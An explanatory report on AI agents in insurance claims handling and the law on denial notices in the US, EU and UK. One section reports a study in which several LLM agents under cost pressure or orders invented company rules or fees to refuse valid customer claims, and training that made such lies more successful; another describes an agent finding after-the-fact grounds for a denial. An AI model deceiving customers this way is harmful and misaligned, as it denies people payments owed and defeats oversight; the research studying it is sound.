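The scoring uses fixed checks to compare the final state of the records with the correct one, and a language model to grade the written work, such as review notes and letters, against a list of requirements. An agent passes only if it satisfies both, so a correct refusal with a bad letter fails.

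The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the company's Claude Code software, passed 41.3% of attempts at utilization review and 28.0% of attempts overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of the utilization reviews and Grok 4.3 passed none. People need 21 steps on average to complete these tasks, which is not especially long.

Chen and colleagues ran every task three times and found that some models were much more consistent than others. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44% of the utilization reviews at least once and 40% every time, so it usually either passed a review on all three runs or failed it on all three. GPT-5.5 passed 48% at least once but only 12% every time, so its results often changed even though the records and policy were the same. This would be awkward to explain to a patient, since a request might be approved on one run and refused on another with no change in the records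 or policy. The pass rates do not show how often the decision itself changed, because an agent could also fail on its paperwork.

The figures are much lower than the 74% to 80% in InsClaimBench, but the two tests measure different things. InsClaimBench gave the models a complete file and a direct question, while Chen and colleagues made agents do the whole job. There were also only 25 utilization reviews, which a language model drafted before people worked through and corrected them. Still, the agents did badly enough that the requirement for a clinician to sign medical denials looks necessary on accuracy grounds alone.

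### Agents under pressure not to pay

These tests measure errors by models that were given no incentive to favor one answer. An insurer saves money when it denies a claim, and its instructions may lead an agent to favor denial. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports an experiment on how agents behave under such incentives.

The researchers built 112 customer-service cases in eight fields, including health-insurance claims. In 64 cases the customer was entitled to what they asked for, and in the rest a refusal was correct. They first asked each model, with no customer present and nothing at stake, what the policy and the record entitled the customer to. They scored a conversation only if the model had answered correctly, so that ignorance could not explain a later false statement.

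The model then played a company's agent in a chat with a simulated customer, after receiving one of three private notes. The first was a neutral instruction to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. The second put the model under pressure over costs but didn't mention lying. The third was an instruction to refuse and make up a reason, and Claude Sonnet 5 had this note in the earlier MRI example. Another language model read each conversation and could count a false statement only if it quoted the exact words. Human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts but rejected about 9% of the false statements it flagged.

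This table gives the share of conversations with a false claim for six of the 18 models. The figures under pressure and under orders are for a customer with medium trust in the agent.

| | Neutral note (%) | Cost pressure (%) | Told to deceive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1 | 13 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 23 | 84 |
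| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 52 | 86 |

Averaged across all 18 models, false claims appeared in about 24% of conversations under cost pressure and 69% under orders. The rate depends heavily on the model, but price and general ability do not reliably predict it. Under cost pressure, the small GPT-5.4-mini made no false claims, while several larger models made them in a third or more of conversations.

The agents were under heavy pressure to keep costs down. In the published example, from a shop, the note told the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation" and said that paying one would count as a serious failure on its record. This comes close to an order to lie, and a milder instruction to keep costs down might produce fewer false claims. The count also includes conversations in which the agent invented a fee or deadline but told the customer at some point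 what they were owed. Excluding these conversations lowers the rate under pressure from 22% to 15% for the 15 models that the researchers could check.

In every field except debt collection, 82% to 96% of the false claims involved an invented or misstated company rule. A denial notice is supposed to cite a rule, so one containing this type of false claim would look ordinary. Among the 11 models that made enough false claims to compare, simulated customers who distrusted the agent caught 72% of the false claims made under cost pressure, while those who trusted it caught 32%. Real policyholders may catch fewer, since the simulated customers could look up the policy instantly.

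#### What reduced the false claims

Removing the pressure worked best. With the neutral note, none of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations. An insurer controls its agent's instructions, so this remedy costs almost nothing, and a regulator could ask to see the instructions.

Training helped less. The researchers further trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on those of its practice conversations in which the customer received what they were owed. False claims under pressure fell from 51% to 40%. Six other training runs aimed at honesty, on this model and on Qwen3.5-27B, did not clearly reduce false claims. When the researchers instead selected conversations by whether another model had flagged a lie, the trained model did not make fewer false claims, but the success rate of those it made under the neutral note rose from 41% to about 76%.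 This happened whether the selection favoured honest conversations or deceptive ones. An insurer that measured only how often its agent made false claims would have missed this increase.

#### How closely this resembles claims handling

The insurance part of the experiment is small, with eight cases per model in which the customer was entitled to something. In the MRI example, the agent deals with the customer but does not decide the claim. Each case also has one right answer, which the model has already stated. Real claims are often uncertain, and there the main risk is probably that a model habitually settles doubts in the insurer's favour, rather than that it lies outright. The experiment was not designed to detect this habit.

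The pressure is realistic, however. The companies in Medicare's WISeR trial earn money when a denial stands, though that incentive would affect an agent only if someone wrote it into the agent's instructions or training. Human staff can face similar pressure, and the lawsuits over nH Predict allege that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set targets for its staff. The experiment also left out the human reviewer that insurers say they have. A reviewer would catch an invented rule only by checking it against the policy.

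### Agents on the claimant's side

Agents can also act for claimants. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that represent a person in dealings with another party whose interests differ. Its 10,298 test and training cases include 300 insurance claims. In these, the agent has to pursue the claim without revealing private facts that the other side could use, such as the claimant being short of money and likely to accept a low offer.

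Before this training, the small model Qwen3-4B leaked 58% of the private information, weighted by how damaging it was, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for GPT-5.5. Huang and colleagues trained three small models against another model that tried to work out the private facts from each reply. Qwen3-4B's leakage fell to 19% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 37% to 6%, and both became slightly better at the task itself.

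An agent that learns to withhold information might also learn to lie. To check, the researchers drew 500 replies from each model before and after training, had another model flag misleading statements, and reviewed the flags by hand. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training. The agents' instructions required them to be truthful, and the training did not reward misrepresentation. Most models did much worse under cost pressure in the other experiment, but the agents here could protect their side by keeping quiet, while an agent that must refuse a valid claim has to give some reason.

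This kind of loyalty suits insurance poorly because policyholders generally have to answer an insurer's relevant questions truthfully, and an agent that withheld too much could cause their claim to be denied. The researchers excluded situations where the law requires disclosure, so their results do not show whether a trained agent would recognise when it must disclose. Only 20 of the 1,041 cases in the final test were insurance claims.

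A second part of the study is more useful for judging denial notices, because it scored reasons as well as decisions. Agents chose between options, such as investments or insurance products, after reading a mix of sound evidence and sales tricks. The researchers scored whether each agent chose correctly and whether the evidence supported each reason it gave. They call the second score faithfulness, though it does not test whether a reason produced the choice. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of correct choices rose from 59% to 71%, and its faithfulness score rose from 71% to 99%.

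Some of that second gain came from the trained models giving fewer reasons, with 15% to 23% of their replies giving only one. Huang and colleagues also found a real improvement, since the reasons for correct choices became better supported. But an insurer that rewarded an agent only for citing well-supported grounds could end up with shorter notices that were accurate but left out other grounds the claimant would need to overcome.

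## What a denial notice must say under United States law

The type of insurance determines whether an insurer breaks United States law by leaving some of its grounds out of a denial notice. Federal law governs most job-based health coverage. Medicare has its own rules, and the states regulate car insurance, home insurance, and life insurance that people buy for themselves.

### Employer health plans

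The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the benefits that private employers provide. Section 503, codified in the U.S. Code as *Claims procedure* (2023), requires written notice "setting forth the specific reasons for such denial" in language the participant can understand. It also entitles the participant to a "full and fair review".

The Labor Department fills in the details in a regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1. The current text is in the eCFR's *Claims procedure*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A health plan that denies a claim must give:

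- "the specific reason or reasons"
- the plan provisions "on which the determination is based"
- anything more the claimant needs to send, and why
- the steps and deadlines for an appeal, and the right to sue afterwards
- any internal rule, guideline or protocol that the plan relied on, or an offer of a free copy
- for a denial over medical necessity or experimental treatment, the clinical judgment as it applies to this patient, or an offer to explain it free of charge

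The last two items let a plan offer an explanation instead of including one in the notice, so a patient who doesn't ask may never learn how the criteria applied to them. Rules under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 narrowed this gap by requiring most health plans to also explain any denial code and describe the standard they used.

Disability insurers have stricter duties. Since April 2018 they have had to explain why they disagree with the claimant's own doctors, with experts they consulted, and with any Social Security disability decision the claimant has sent them. They must also set out the internal criteria they relied on or state that none exist. An insurer that used a model's cut-off score would have trouble truthfully stating that no such criteria exist.

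The regulation's definition of "relevant" probably covers algorithms, though it does not mention them. A claimant can ask for free copies of everything relevant to the claim, including anything "submitted, considered, or generated" in making the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it. A predicted length of treatment and the notes that one agent passes to another both seem to qualify. But the claimant will get these records only if they know to ask and the insurer has kept them.

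### Medicare Advantage

Private Medicare plans, now called Medicare Advantage, follow different rules. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*, which use the old name Medicare + Choice, refer members to Medicare for those rules. Under 42 CFR 422.568, a plan's denial notice must use CMS-approved language, "state the specific reasons for the denial" and explain how to ask for a reconsideration.

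These requirements resemble ERISA's, but Medicare also regulates how a plan reaches its decision. Under 42 CFR 422.101, the plan must judge medical necessity from the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. It may use its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish any it uses.

CMS applied these rules to software in a February 2024 memo to Medicare Advantage plans. A plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision, but it breaks the rules if the algorithm bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own record. In CMS's example, software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the plan may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

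The real reason for a denial is therefore a separate legal question. If a plan stopped paying for a nursing home solely because a model predicted a 17-day stay, the denial would be unlawful even if the notice cited a genuine coverage rule. The word "alone" leaves plans some room, since a reviewer who sees the prediction and then glances at the patient's chart has arguably relied on both. Some laws also specify who must make the decision, which is separate from what the notice must say.

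### Prior authorization since January 2026

Since January 1, 2026, a CMS rule, CMS-0057-F, has required many payers to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization. It applies to Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, the children's health programme CHIP, and insurers on the federal marketplace. It does not cover drugs, employer plans or traditional Medicare. Because traditional Medicare is excluded, the WISeR companies that sent blank or incomplete letters are subject to other Medicare rules.

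The payer must give this reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, whether by fax, by phone or through a portal. A doctor who reads that the file lacks proof of six weeks of physical therapy knows which page to send, while the patient might not. Most of these payers must also decide within seven days, or 72 hours for urgent requests, but marketplace insurers are exempt from those deadlines.

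When CMS issued the rule in 2024, it suggested several kinds of reason that would be specific enough. A payer could cite the plan provision or the coverage criteria, or explain in a narrative why the care was not necessary. A payer could give the doctor any of these reasons for the denial without revealing that software had flagged the request for closer review, or why.

### Property, car and life insurance

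For most other insurance, the duty to explain a denial comes from state versions of the model law on unfair claims practices. The model law requires a prompt, "reasonable and accurate" explanation of the basis for a denial.

California's version, in section 790.03 of its Insurance Code, requires a reasonable explanation of "the basis relied on in the insurance policy". Under the state's claims regulation, an insurer that denies a policyholder's claim must also do so in writing, "listing all bases" for the denial that are "then within the insurer's knowledge", with the facts and law behind each one. If the insurer relies on an exclusion, it must cite the exclusion and explain how it applies.

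In the flooded kitchen example, an insurer that knows the policy had lapsed and also believes the water seeped in slowly would have to give the homeowner both grounds for denial. It is less clear whether an insurer "knows" about the lapse if an autonomous agent found it and no employee read the finding. California wrote the regulation long before insurers had such agents. The regulation also makes an exception for information that could alert a claimant to a fraud investigation, which the insurer may withhold.

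The California Supreme Court held in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988) that policyholders can't sue under section 790.03 itself. The insurance commissioner enforces that section, though policyholders can still sue over the contract. In *Waller v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995), the same court held that an insurer does not lose a ground for denial just by omitting it from its letter. The policyholder has to show that the insurer meant to give up the ground or misled them in a way that harmed them. A notice that omits a ground may therefore break the regulation without stopping the insurer from using that ground in court.

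### Reasons first given in court

ERISA is much stricter with insurers on this point. In the Ninth Circuit case *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), Blue Shield refused to pay for Jeanene Harlick's anorexia treatment at a residential centre, saying her plan did not cover residential care. When a state regulator asked for the reason on a form, Blue Shield ticked the box for coverage and left the one for medical necessity blank.

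The court decided that a California mental health law required Blue Shield to pay for the treatment if it was medically necessary, even if the plan excluded it. Blue Shield first disputed the medical need after oral argument in the appeals court, and asked to reopen the question. The court refused and ordered it to pay, because Blue Shield should have told Harlick about every ground it had while it was still handling her claim, and could not save one for later.

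In *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to judges as well as insurers. Vicki Collier, an insurance sales agent, had stopped working because of pain in her neck, back and arms. Lincoln wrote twice that she did not meet the plan's definition of disability. Two doctors Lincoln consulted thought her pain was out of proportion to the medical findings, but Lincoln left those doubts out of its final letter. At trial it argued for the first time that she was not credible, and the judge agreed.

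The appeals court reversed. The trial judge did not have to defer to Lincoln and could weigh the evidence afresh, but only to test the reasons Lincoln had given Collier while handling her claim. If Lincoln had told her that it doubted her account, she could have answered with more evidence. The court also found that merely repeating the plan's definition of disability "fell far short" of a specific reason.

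The Ninth Circuit's *Solis v. T-Mobile US, Inc* (2025) concerned bills for hernia repairs that surgeons had done in the same session as stomach operations. United's lawyers offered several reasons for refusing to pay, including the type of stitch and the shared incision. The court accepted that the billing manual might support these reasons but rejected them because United had never given them to the claimants.

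The consequences of leaving a ground out of a denial notice vary. Blue Shield had to pay for the treatment. Lincoln got a new decision from the trial court, limited to its original reasons. In the disc-replacement case described earlier, the Ninth Circuit let Cigna decide the claim again. An insurer that omits a valid ground therefore risks being unable to rely on it later, but a claimant who wins in court may only receive another denial with better reasons.

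### Answering the patient's doctor

The most influential recent case on the content of denial notices is the Tenth Circuit's *D. K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023). The patient, A.K., was a middle-school girl with a long history of self-harm who had repeatedly relapsed soon after leaving round-the-clock care. Her doctors recommended a long stay in a residential centre. United paid for three months and then denied further coverage.

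Five reviewers considered the extension. The first two thought she appeared to need the care but refused it because of an exclusion her plan did not contain. After her parents pointed this out, a third reviewer decided the care was not medically necessary, noting that her diagnosis was unchanged and that she had not recently harmed herself. Her parents appealed with another doctor's letter and asked what weight United would give it. The fourth reviewer repeated the third's reasons without mentioning the letter. An outside reviewer then mentioned the doctors' advice but did not address the reasons behind it.

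The court held that United did not have to defer to the doctors but did have to respond to them. It also found that the letters stated conclusions without citing anything in the medical record. The letters made four observations about A.K.'s condition, such as that she "continued to act out behaviorally", which the court said could equally have supported further treatment. The court upheld an order that United pay, without giving the company another chance to decide the claim.

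United argued that its reviewers' internal notes showed they had considered the doctors' opinions. The court would not rely on the notes because a family cannot respond to notes it has never seen. A court would presumably treat an agent's stored reasoning the same way, so even careful consideration of a doctor's letter would not help the insurer unless it appeared in the notice.

United asked the Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, United relied on *Black & Decker v. Nord* (2003), in which the Supreme Court refused to impose a "discrete burden of explanation" on plans when they credit reliable evidence over a treating doctor's view. The Tenth Circuit denied the request, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

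Other courts have followed. In the Sixth Circuit's *T. E. v. Anthem Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2026), Anthem approved 21 days of residential treatment for a child and then refused more, although nobody had documented a change in the child's condition. The court found that Anthem had picked favourable parts of the record and had not explained why it changed its position. Internal notes were again not enough to uphold the denial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Implies New Requirements for Denial of Coverage Communications*. Sessions (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Decries Anthem Residential Treatment Denial as Arbitrary and Capricious*, suggests that courts are becoming less tolerant of uninformative letters after years of often accepting them.

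Hinshaw, a law firm that represents insurers, reads the trend more narrowly. It says the denials that courts have struck down under this approach mostly concern residential treatment for mental illness, often on facts that were bad for the insurer. The firm also points to *E.W. v. Health Net*, in which the Tenth Circuit upheld a denial later in 2023. Health Net's criteria required certain symptoms within the past week, and its letters stated that the patient had shown none. There was little in the record to cite because the denial rested on the absence of symptoms.

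The duty to respond to a doctor works partly because responding takes effort. A human reviewer who has to answer a psychiatrist's letter must at least read it, and may change their mind while writing the reply. An agent can write the reply after the decision, as easily as it can find a ground for refusal. As insurers automate denial notices, I expect the notices to contain better answers to doctors, but those answers will be weaker evidence that anyone considered the doctor's view.

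### Reasons that change during an appeal

Courts also grow suspicious when an insurer keeps changing its reasons. The trial judge in *D.K.* listed United's shifting rationale as a separate fault, though the Tenth Circuit did not need to rule on it. Three months later, the Tenth Circuit faulted United again in the David P. case described earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *United Healthcare Must Reassess Residential Treatment Denials* (2023) reports that the court cited inconsistent denials among the failings.

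In a similar complaint, a Colorado father alleges that Cigna refused to cover his son's residential treatment, changed its reasons over several appeals and missed legal deadlines (Romero, 2026, *Cigna allegedly ran the clock on a teen's mental health claims*). His allegations do not show that software had any part in the denials.

An insurer does not necessarily break the law by changing its reason for a denial. ERISA's regulation lets a disability insurer rely on a new reason in an appeal if it gives the claimant the reason early enough to respond, and the Affordable Care Act rules do the same for most health plans. Sometimes the change corrects an error. United had to abandon its first reason for refusing A.K.'s treatment because the exclusion it cited did not exist.

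Hinshaw advises insurers to keep their rationale consistent because courts are suspicious of changes, but consistency is poor evidence of honesty. Cigna gave the same reason in every letter about the disc replacement, and that reason was not a valid ground for denial under the plan. An insurer could also use software to remove discrepancies between each new letter and the earlier ones without changing how anyone decided the claim.

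### Two readings of "specific reason"

These rules leave open whether a "specific reason" is a valid ground for refusal under the policy or the actual cause of the refusal. On the second reading, a notice that cites a valid ground is inadequate if that ground did not cause the refusal.

The valid-ground reading fits the purpose courts usually give for the duty, which is to let the claimant prepare an appeal. A patient who learns that the plan covers therapy only while she is improving knows what to prove, whatever first prompted the refusal. The reading also fits how courts work, since they compare the letter with the plan and the medical record and don't ask what the reviewer was thinking. In *E.W.*, it was enough that the letters applied the criteria to the facts.

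A divided Ninth Circuit panel took a similar view in *R. R. v. California Physicians' Service* (2026), a case about a teenager's residential treatment. The majority upheld the denial even though Blue Shield both decided the claims and paid them, according to Health Law Weekly's *Ninth Circuit Won't Revive Challenge to Blue Shield's Mental Health Treatment Denial* (2026). It did not require Blue Shield to explain its whole process of interpretation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Administrator's Denial of Residential Mental Health Benefits Under ERISA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the majority had given too little weight to that conflict of interest and to the treating providers' evidence.

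There is also a practical argument that a reviewer may not know exactly why a case seemed weak, and three committee members may each have a different reason. If the policy does exclude the claim, the claimant was never entitled to the money.

The text better supports the actual-cause reading. Section 503 requires a notice to give the reasons "for such denial", and the regulation requires it to give the provisions on which the decision "is based" and the internal rules "relied upon". The regulation's drafters distinguished relying on material from considering it. They let claimants request material the plan considered, "without regard to whether" it relied on it, but did not use that language in the notice requirement.

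The cases on late reasons support the same conclusion. In *Solis* and the disc-replacement case, the plans may have had valid grounds, but the courts would not uphold the denials on those grounds. If any valid ground were enough, it should not matter much who found it or when. The regulation also requires plans to have safeguards for applying their terms consistently to similar claimants. Nobody can check that consistency from notices that omit what distinguished one claimant from another.

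But the courts in these cases were enforcing a deadline for giving reasons. None of them rejected a valid, timely reason that the record supported on the ground that something else had driven the decision. In *Collier*, if Lincoln privately disbelieved Collier all along, her credibility was a real reason for the denial, yet the court excluded it because Lincoln had not put it in the letters. The actual-cause reading better describes what the law requires, but courts have mostly enforced the duty to state a valid ground in time.

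The difference is easiest to see in a notice. Suppose that an employer health plan sends this one, with the usual page on appeals and the right to sue attached:

> We cannot approve visits 17 to 24 of physical therapy for your left knee. Section 6.3 of your plan covers therapy only while it produces measurable improvement. Your therapist recorded the same knee flexion, 105 degrees, on March 3 and March 24. If you appeal, please send any measurement that shows improvement since March 3.

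This is a good notice on the valid-ground reading. It cites the provision, applies it to accurate facts from the patient's record, and tells her what to send. It is clearer than most of the letters in the cases above.

Suppose a predictive model estimated that a patient of her age with her operation would need 16 visits. The insurer's system rejects requests that exceed the estimate, and a reviewer accepted the result. An agent searched the plan and the file for a ground for denial only afterward, and found the two matching measurements. A counterfactual test would show that the estimate caused the denial, because the system would still refuse the visits if the second measurement were 115 degrees but would approve them if the estimate were 24 visits. The notice fails the actual-cause reading completely, although every sentence about the plan and the patient is true.

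The notice probably breaks the regulation as well. A cut-off at the predicted number of visits looks like an internal rule that the plan relied on, so the plan should have disclosed it or offered a copy. The insurer would have a better argument if the reviewer had seen the estimate but then studied the measurements. Under Medicare Advantage, the denial itself would also be a problem, because it would rest on a prediction.

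The patient cannot tell any of this from the letter. She might go back to her therapist, record 112 degrees and appeal. The estimate is still 16 visits, so the system refuses again, and the agent looks for another provision to cite. If it finds one, her second letter will give a different reason, and the change may be the only outward sign that neither reason was the real one.

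## Rights to an explanation in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In Europe, the physical therapy patient might have another way to find out about the 16-visit estimate. Data protection law lets people ask a company how software used their information to reach a decision about them, whatever reason the denial notice gave. This right is very limited for insurance claims because it generally applies only when no human took a real part in the decision.

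National law governs most insurance contracts in the EU, and EU law has no general counterpart to ERISA's list of what a denial notice must contain. One exception is the Motor Insurance Directive, which requires an insurer that disputes a claim from someone hurt by an insured driver to send a "reasoned reply" within three months.

### Decisions made solely by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A claim denial would normally have such an effect, since it concerns money that may be owed under a contract. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person never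 invokes it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

These exceptions are narrower for health data. Software may decide alone using such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a health insurer can't rely only on its contract. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is such a law. It lets insurers decide a claim automatically if they grant it in full. They may refuse one automatically only by applying binding fee schedules for medical treatment, and must then tell the customer about the right to human intervention. Medicare's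 WISeR trial similarly treats approvals and denials differently.

Article 15 of the GDPR adds the right to an explanation. Anyone may ask a company for the personal data it holds on them, and the company normally has a month to answer. Where Article 22 applies, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### When a score counts as a decision

The *OQ* case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the bureau for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

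The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the bureau would have made no decision and the bank would generally not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

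The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the Court took that description from the German court. A fraud score that leads to refusal in almost every case would fit the ruling well, but one that leads to refusal half the time might not.

### What the company has to explain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

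The CJEU ruled that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real profile differed from the one she had received, the firm had to explain how it produced the real one. This ruling is closer to the actual-cause reading of "specific reason" than anything in the American cases.

The explanation must also be short and clear enough to use. Sending the algorithm or describing every step is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the software used. For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting a counterfactual test.

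If a European insurer's software had refused the knee patient's extra visits with no human involved, the insurer would have to tell her that its model had predicted 16 visits based on her age and operation. An explanation that mentioned only her knee flexion would be inadequate, because no measurement would have changed the outcome.

The counterfactual approach works badly when a claim fails on two grounds. If a claim is both late and excluded, changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal. An insurer that tested one fact at a time might conclude that neither mattered, so it would have to test them together.

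Claimants will also find it hard to check what they receive. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, the value given to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt these requirements. Under its ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that normally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. An insurer that treats its fraud model as a trade secret can't decide for itself to withhold an explanation.

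### When a handler approves an agent's recommendation

Neither case involved an insurer or a language-model agent. Suppose a Spanish insurer builds a system like Allianz's Project Nemo, in which agents recommend a refusal and a handler approves it.

If the handler reads the file, checks the weather records and sometimes disagrees, software has not decided alone, so Article 22 doesn't apply and the customer has no clear right to learn how the agents reasoned. She can still request her personal data. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court treated the profile the firm had generated about CK as data she could obtain, so the Spanish customer could probably get her fraud score and perhaps the agents' findings about her.

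If the handler approves nearly every recommendation within seconds, a claimant can cite SCHUFA to argue that the software's recommendation was itself the decision. The insurer would reply that SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, neither of which could be made to explain the score, whereas here one company holds all the information. That distinction is fair when the insurer runs the software itself, but weaker when it buys scores from a vendor. A court could also find, without relying on SCHUFA, that a handler who never really considers a claim has not taken part in the decision. A high approval rate alone would not prove this, because handlers should accept most recommendations if most are correct.

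If Article 22 applies, the insurer must explain the software's logic and also qualify for one of the exceptions. It would struggle to show that automated refusals are *necessary* for the contract when it already employs people who can decide claims, so it has a strong incentive to show that the handler decided. If it succeeds, the customer loses the right to an explanation of the software's logic, and she may learn less about the software after a careful review than after a sham one.

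### The AI Act leaves out most claims handling

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation even when a human handler signs off the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision.

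The insurance entry in Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not claims handling. Someone refused life insurance could use Article 86 to request an explanation, but a widow refused payment under a life policy normally could not.

Some public health insurers may be an exception. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to decide who gets essential benefits, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that grant, reduce or revoke these benefits in this category. Germany's statutory health funds are public bodies, so an agent assessing their members' treatment requests could be high-risk, even though the same agent at a private insurer would not be.

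In another example in the draft, a consultancy's managers decide on promotions and write their justifications, and an AI assistant then improves the wording. The Commission considers this assistant exempt because it does not influence the decision. By analogy, a tool that edits the wording of a life underwriter's finished refusal letter would probably be exempt, but a tool that chose the reasons would not fit the example.

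#### When the rules apply

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. For uses listed in Annex III, including life and health underwriting, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. The law firm also describes a grace period under which the rules cover existing systems only if their design changes significantly after the deadline.

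It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended timetable, reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general application date and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Until December 2027, an insurer can argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

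### EIOPA's expectations for claims

The most relevant EU document for claims handling is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions, addressed to national supervisors in August 2025. It covers insurance uses of AI that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It explains how existing insurance law applies to these uses and adds no new requirements.

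EIOPA expects an insurer to explain, if the customer asks, how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them. The explanation must be in simple, non-technical language. EIOPA does not limit this to decisions that software makes alone, so it would cover the Spanish customer, even though a handler approved the refusal. However, supervisors apply this expectation to insurers, and she could not sue on EIOPA's opinion.

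EIOPA is more lenient about the kind of software that agents use. It accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that process text, images or video reach a particular output. Where no suitable alternative exists, insurers may compensate for this with measures such as human oversight. Oversight may catch a wrong refusal, but it doesn't help a handler tell the customer why the agent recommended it.

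EIOPA asks insurers to keep records of training data, testing data and modelling methods so that others can reproduce and trace the model's results. It does not specifically ask for a record of the decision on each claim, which an insurer would need to answer a customer's question months later.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards.

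A UK insurer may now let software refuse many home or motor claims by itself. It must tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health or other sensitive data. Without explicit consent, such a decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and must also serve a substantial public interest. Under UK data protection law, handling insurance claims can already meet the public interest condition, so health insurers may be able to automate refusals without explicit consent.

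Under the new articles, a decision counts as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, so heavy reliance on fraud scores would count against an insurer that claimed its handler was meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The new safeguards do not mention the software's logic, so customers who want it explained still have to use Article 15. UK courts may take SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both after Brexit.

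#### The FCA's rules on claims

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires UK insurers, under chapter 8 of its insurance conduct rules (ICOBS), to handle claims promptly and fairly, help policyholders to claim, and not reject a claim unreasonably. The chapter contains no general list of what a denial notice must say. If an insurer rejects a customer's complaint, separate FCA rules require it to give reasons.

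Under ICOBS, it is generally unreasonable for an insurer to refuse a claim because the consumer broke a policy condition that had nothing to do with the loss, unless there is evidence of fraud. An insurer could not use an unlocked window as a reason to refuse the flooded kitchen claim, but an agent searching the policy for a reason to refuse could easily cite a condition that windows be locked.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, more broadly requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way that helps customers make informed decisions, and test important communications where appropriate. Such tests would show whether customers understand a denial notice, but not whether the stated reason is the one the agent relied on. The Duty also requires firms to act in good faith, which the FCA defines in terms of honesty and fair and open dealing.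 An insurer that knowingly gave a different reason would probably breach this requirement. It is less clear what good faith requires of an insurer that never found out what its agent had relied on.

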